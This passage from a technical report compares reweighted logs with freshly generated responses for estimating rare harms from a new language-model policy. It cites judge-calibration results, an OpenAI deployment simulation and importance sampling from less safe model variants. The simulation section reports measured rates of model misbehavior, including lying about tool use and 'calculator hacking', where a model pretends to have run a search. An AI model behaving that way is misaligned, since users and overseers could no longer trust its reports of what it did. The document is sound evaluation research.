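If the log already exists, the number of steps on which the two policies differ matters more than the length of the run. Steps on which they agree have a weight of 1 and add no noise. In the worked example, the weight for a long conversation with three borderline requests has a second moment of 2³ = 8, which is manageable with a large log. With ten, the second moment is 1,024, and the analyst needs either a model of what happens between steps or new data.

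## Generating new responses instead of reweighting old ones

A developer can run the new policy on logged requests and store the responses without showing them to users, whereas a doctor can't learn how a patient would react to a drug without giving it. If a person or an automated judge can score the harm from the text alone, each new response supplies a potential outcome that the log lacks. The analyst then doesn't need weights or the old policy's responses.

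Generating new responses can require far fewer responses than reweighting logged ones. In the worked example, estimating the probability of a score of 100 to within 20% takes 390,000 responses from the new policy, compared with 1.1 million logged ones. If the developer knows that ordinary requests never score 100, 39,000 new responses to borderline requests are enough. New responses also help with the 1% of borderline requests that the filter kept from getting a full answer. A million requests contain 1,000 of these, and the developer can generate a full answer to each without showing it to users. If none scores 100, the filtered requests can add at most about 0.2 per 100,000 to the probability of that score. The small live test described earlier exposed users to 50 such answers and gave a limit of 3.5 per 100,000.

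The developer cannot generate what happens after a new response. Dangerous instructions, for example, do no physical harm until someone follows them. The developer can therefore use new responses to estimate how often the new policy would produce harmful content, which can differ from how often harm would follow. Only records of real use contain the user's reaction.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared reweighted logs with fresh responses on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered every prompt. Llama 3.3 70B was the logging policy. The other four were an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful policy.

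Quality scores from GPT-5 served as the truth, so the results show agreement with GPT-5 and not with people or real outcomes. A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every response. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the judge by using a sample of responses with both scores to convert its scores into expected GPT-5 scores. Each estimator then ranked the policies by mean quality, with these results averaged over different sample sizes and numbers of GPT-5 labels:

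| Estimator | Responses used | Pairs of policies ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, raw weights | Logged | 38.3% |
| Weighting, stabilised weights | Logged | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Logged and fresh | 94.1% |
| Average judge score, not calibrated | Fresh | 90.9% |
| Average judge score, calibrated | Fresh | 94.4% |

Weighting ranked the pairs no better than guessing, which would get half of them right. The raw weights gave an effective sample size below 1% of the log for the three policies that differed from the logging policy. Landesberg and Narayan stabilised the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but the rankings remained close to chance. As with the constant treatment rate in Li's benchmark, smoothing the weights removed the variation that the effective sample size measures,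 but added no information about responses the old policy rarely gave.

The doubly robust result does not show that the logs helped, because that estimator also used fresh responses to predict each new policy's mean. Its correction multiplied each record's weight by the difference between two versions of the calibration, one based on all the labelled responses and one that left out the part of the data containing that record. These two versions should rarely differ by much, so the correction should have changed the estimate little. The experiment does not test a correction based on outcomes that the judge could not see.

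All these results concern mean quality. To check the calibration for a new policy, Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 expensive labels and testing whether the calibrated judge's average error is zero. In their data, the unhelpful policy failed this test because the judge overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that a policy can pass even if the judge is wrong at the extremes. In the worked example, 200 responses from the new policy would include an average of 0.013 responses that score 100, so the test would almost never detect a judge that missed all such responses.

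### Text probabilities and coverage

To weight a logged response, the analyst needs the probability that each model would write exactly that text. Landesberg and Narayan fed the text back through each model and multiplied the probabilities of its tokens. For an identical copy of the logging model, every weight should equal 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but they got 26%. Possible causes include mismatches in how the systems split text into tokens, and rounding and randomness in the hosting service.

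Small errors in token probabilities compound over a response, just as small differences between models do. Independent errors of about 7% per token are enough to cause a problem over 300 tokens. A developer can avoid some of this by storing the old model's probabilities as that model generates the response, but must still compute the new model's probabilities afterwards.

Landesberg and Narayan also measure how often the old policy writes the kind of text the new one would. They call a response typical of the new policy if its average negative log probability per token under that policy is at or below the 90th percentile for the policy's own responses. Coverage is the share of logged responses that are typical. It was 79.6% for the identical copy (which should have scored 90%), 49.4% for the changed prompt, 25.6% for the unhelpful policy and 19.0% for the larger model. They advise against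 relying on logs alone when coverage is below 70%.

Low coverage limits the precision of weighting. Let c_π be the share of the new policy's responses that are typical, here 90%, and c_β the share of logged responses that are. For the typical records to represent the new policy, their weights must average c_π/c_β. Their average squared weight is at least the square of that, so they contribute at least c_π²/c_β to the second moment of the weights. If the outcome of every typical response has a variance of at least σ², the standard error of the weighted estimate is at least

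$$\frac{\sigma\,c_\pi}{\sqrt{c_\beta\,n}}\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where χ² is zero if the typical records all have the same weight and grows as their weights become more uneven.

Landesberg and Narayan calculate that this limit multiplies the standard error by 60.5 for the changed prompt and 23.8 for the larger model. Coverage alone accounts for factors of only 1.3 and 2.1. Most of the increase must therefore come from uneven weights among typical responses, which the coverage measure does not capture. The changed prompt has better coverage but a larger increase in standard error, so high coverage is not enough to make logs reliable.

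The limit also applies only when outcomes vary for the same text. If a fixed judge always gives the same text the same score, σ is zero and the formula sets no limit, although uneven weights still make the estimate noisy. Harm that depends on what users do does vary for the same text.

Exact probabilities would not remove the problem for long responses. Landesberg and Narayan simulated text with known probabilities and policies that differed moderately or strongly. As responses lengthened from 25 to 400 tokens, coverage fell from over 80% to under 1%, and the error from weighting grew 20- to 50-fold. The error with fresh responses stayed about the same at every length.

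### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues used newly generated responses to forecast misbehavior that occurs in as few as one or two of every 100,000 responses. Their data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They kept each sampled conversation up to one of the user's messages and had a candidate model write the next response. They then used a grader model to check the response for 20 categories of misbehavior, and the share of responses in each category was the forecast. After release, they used the same grader to measure the rates in real conversations.

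For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts after release but before looking at the real rates. They had registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.
- The forecasts would beat estimates from a set of prompts that had caused misbehavior before. They did so in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the inputs after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory.
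- No new type of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. Their audit found none.

The results for five categories show how uneven the forecasts were, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Category | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
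| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest miss, by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

The simulation was most useful when behavior changed. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Its errors are less reassuring, because eight of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content for GPT-5.4 were too low and only two were too high.

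Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, to separate errors caused by the simulated environment from errors caused by changed requests. The requests in this run match those in the real deployment, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the simulated environment, for instance from tools that respond differently. Comparing this run with the one on the previous model's conversations isolates the effect of changed requests. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

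They suspect that the main problem was a mismatch between the sampling software used in the simulation and in production, which they have since fixed. Agents are harder to simulate because the results of their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate test on coding tasks by OpenAI staff, another model simulated the tools. A judge model then saw pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had the original run, the code, past tool results and read-only access to services, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

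If the environment distorts the old and new models' rates in the same way, a developer can correct for it by simulating both. The simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 for the previous model and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying the previous model's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives 54, which is much closer to 63.4 than the simulated rate alone. But across the nine categories with comparable published figures, this correction reduces the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4.

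An error of the usual size could hide the increase in severe harm in the worked example, where the new policy makes scores of 100 about 2.3 times as frequent. For rarer failures, the simulation may produce no cases. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### What a doubly robust correction would need

Deployment simulation resembles the direct method. It draws one action a′ᵢ from the new policy for each logged context instead of summing over all actions, and uses a grader ĝ in place of the fitted outcome model:

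$$\hat S_{\text{sim}}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat g(t;x_i,a'_i),\qquad a'_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i).$$

A doubly robust version would add the usual correction, which here is the grader's weighted errors on the logged responses. This helps only if the log has better harm labels than the grader's own, such as confirmed harms or careful human reviews. If the same grader produced the labels, the correction is zero. The correction also requires overlap and reliable text probabilities, which are usually unavailable when one language model replaces another.

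These two conditions are much easier to meet when the same model writes the text and the new policy changes only how often it answers fully. The weights in the worked example are then 3 and 0.5. Suppose the grader underestimates the risk of full answers to borderline requests by half, giving them a 0.0005 chance of a score of 100 when the true chance is 0.001. The estimate from fresh responses alone is 3.4 per 100,000. The correction adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 3 × 0.0005, or 3.0 per 100,000, which brings the estimate to the true 6.4. But the correction is nearly as noisy as plain weighting, so it needs about as large a log.

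### Importance sampling for rare outputs

When harm is visible in the text, the developer can also choose a more efficient way to generate responses. If a model answers a certain request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary samples will probably contain no harmful answer. Importance sampling draws the responses from a less safe version of the model, q, which gives such answers more often. It then weights each response by its probability under the real model, p, divided by its probability under q:

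$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1\{y_i\text{ is harmful}\}.$$

This is inverse propensity weighting with a logging policy that the analyst designs. Douglas and colleagues' best logging policy for measuring harm causes extra harm, which is a serious drawback with real users but not when nobody receives the outputs. Text probabilities are also easier to handle, because the analyst can run both models on the same system and choose a sampling model that is close to the one being evaluated.

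*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. At that probability, 10,000 samples would contain only one harmful answer on average, so the paper's estimates for much rarer outputs have no reliable reference value.

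In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested their method on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing in the response, a simple stand-in for harm whose true probability they could calculate from ordinary responses. They added up the chance the model gave that token at each step until it appeared, then averaged over responses. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to build the sampling model.

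Individual estimates were still rough. On the smaller of the two models tested, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples each, for events rarer than one in 10 million, were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The tests also measured the probability of a given token, and a harmful response can take far more forms than a response containing that token.

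Yang and colleagues' variance formula shows where the savings come from:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu^2}{N}\Big[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\Big].$$

Here μ is the true probability, r is the share of sampled responses that are harmful, and χ² measures how much the sampling model's mix of harmful responses differs from the real model's. If r is 0.5 and χ² is 1, 75 samples give a relative standard error of 20%, however rare the harm is. For a harm with a probability of one in a billion, ordinary sampling would need 25 billion samples for the same precision.

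The estimate can be far off if the sampling model rarely or never produces some types of harmful response. Suppose the real model's harmful responses are of two equally likely types, and the sampling model always produces harmful responses but only one in 10,000 is of the second type. With 500 samples, about 95% of estimates miss the second type and come out at half the true probability. Most of the others are more than ten times too high. Yang and colleagues point out that a high effective sample size cannot rule out this error, because it depends only on the responses that the sampling model produced.

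These methods estimate the risk of one request at a time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that even a harmless-looking rewording can change that risk by several orders of magnitude, so the developer still needs a large sample of logged requests. Importance sampling reduces the noise from randomness in the responses but not from the choice of requests. If one in a thousand borderline requests caused all the severe harm, as in an earlier variant of the worked example, the developer would need about 25,000 borderline requests even if it knew each request's risk exactly, compared with 39,000 under ordinary sampling with one response per request.

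### Choosing between logs and fresh responses

The choice depends mainly on what the new policy changes and where the harm becomes visible.

| What changes | Where harm is visible | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| A choice among a few actions, with recorded probabilities | In what happens to users | Logs |
| The model that writes the text | In the text | Fresh responses |
| How often the same model answers fully | Partly in the text, partly in recorded outcomes | Both |
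| The model that writes the text | In what happens to users | Both, with an added assumption, or a small live test |

Landesberg and Narayan reach a similar conclusion for mean quality. They recommend generating fresh responses by default for open-ended text, but think reweighting logs can work for short outputs, choices between tools and nearly identical models. Long conversations are difficult for both approaches. Reweighting multiplies the weights at every step, and generating fresh responses after the first turn requires a simulated user, who may not react as a real user would.

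In the last row of the table, the analyst can divide the problem in two. Fresh responses show how often the new model produces each type of content c, and logs show how often harm followed that type of content in the past:

$$S_\pi(t)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_c \Pr{}_\pi(c\mid x)\,\Pr(Y\ge t\mid x,c)\Big].$$

This works only if the content type captures everything about the response that affects harm, and if the old policy produced every type. A more capable model can easily break the first condition. Suppose its full answers to borderline requests are more useful to people who intend harm and lead to a score of 100 twice as often as the old model's. The combined estimate would still be 6.4 per 100,000, but the true value would be 12.4.

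Landesberg and Narayan's check for this kind of error requires outcomes from the new policy. The developer can collect these privately before release if GPT-5 or a human reviewer supplies them, but if the outcome is harm to users, the developer has to let some users use the new model.
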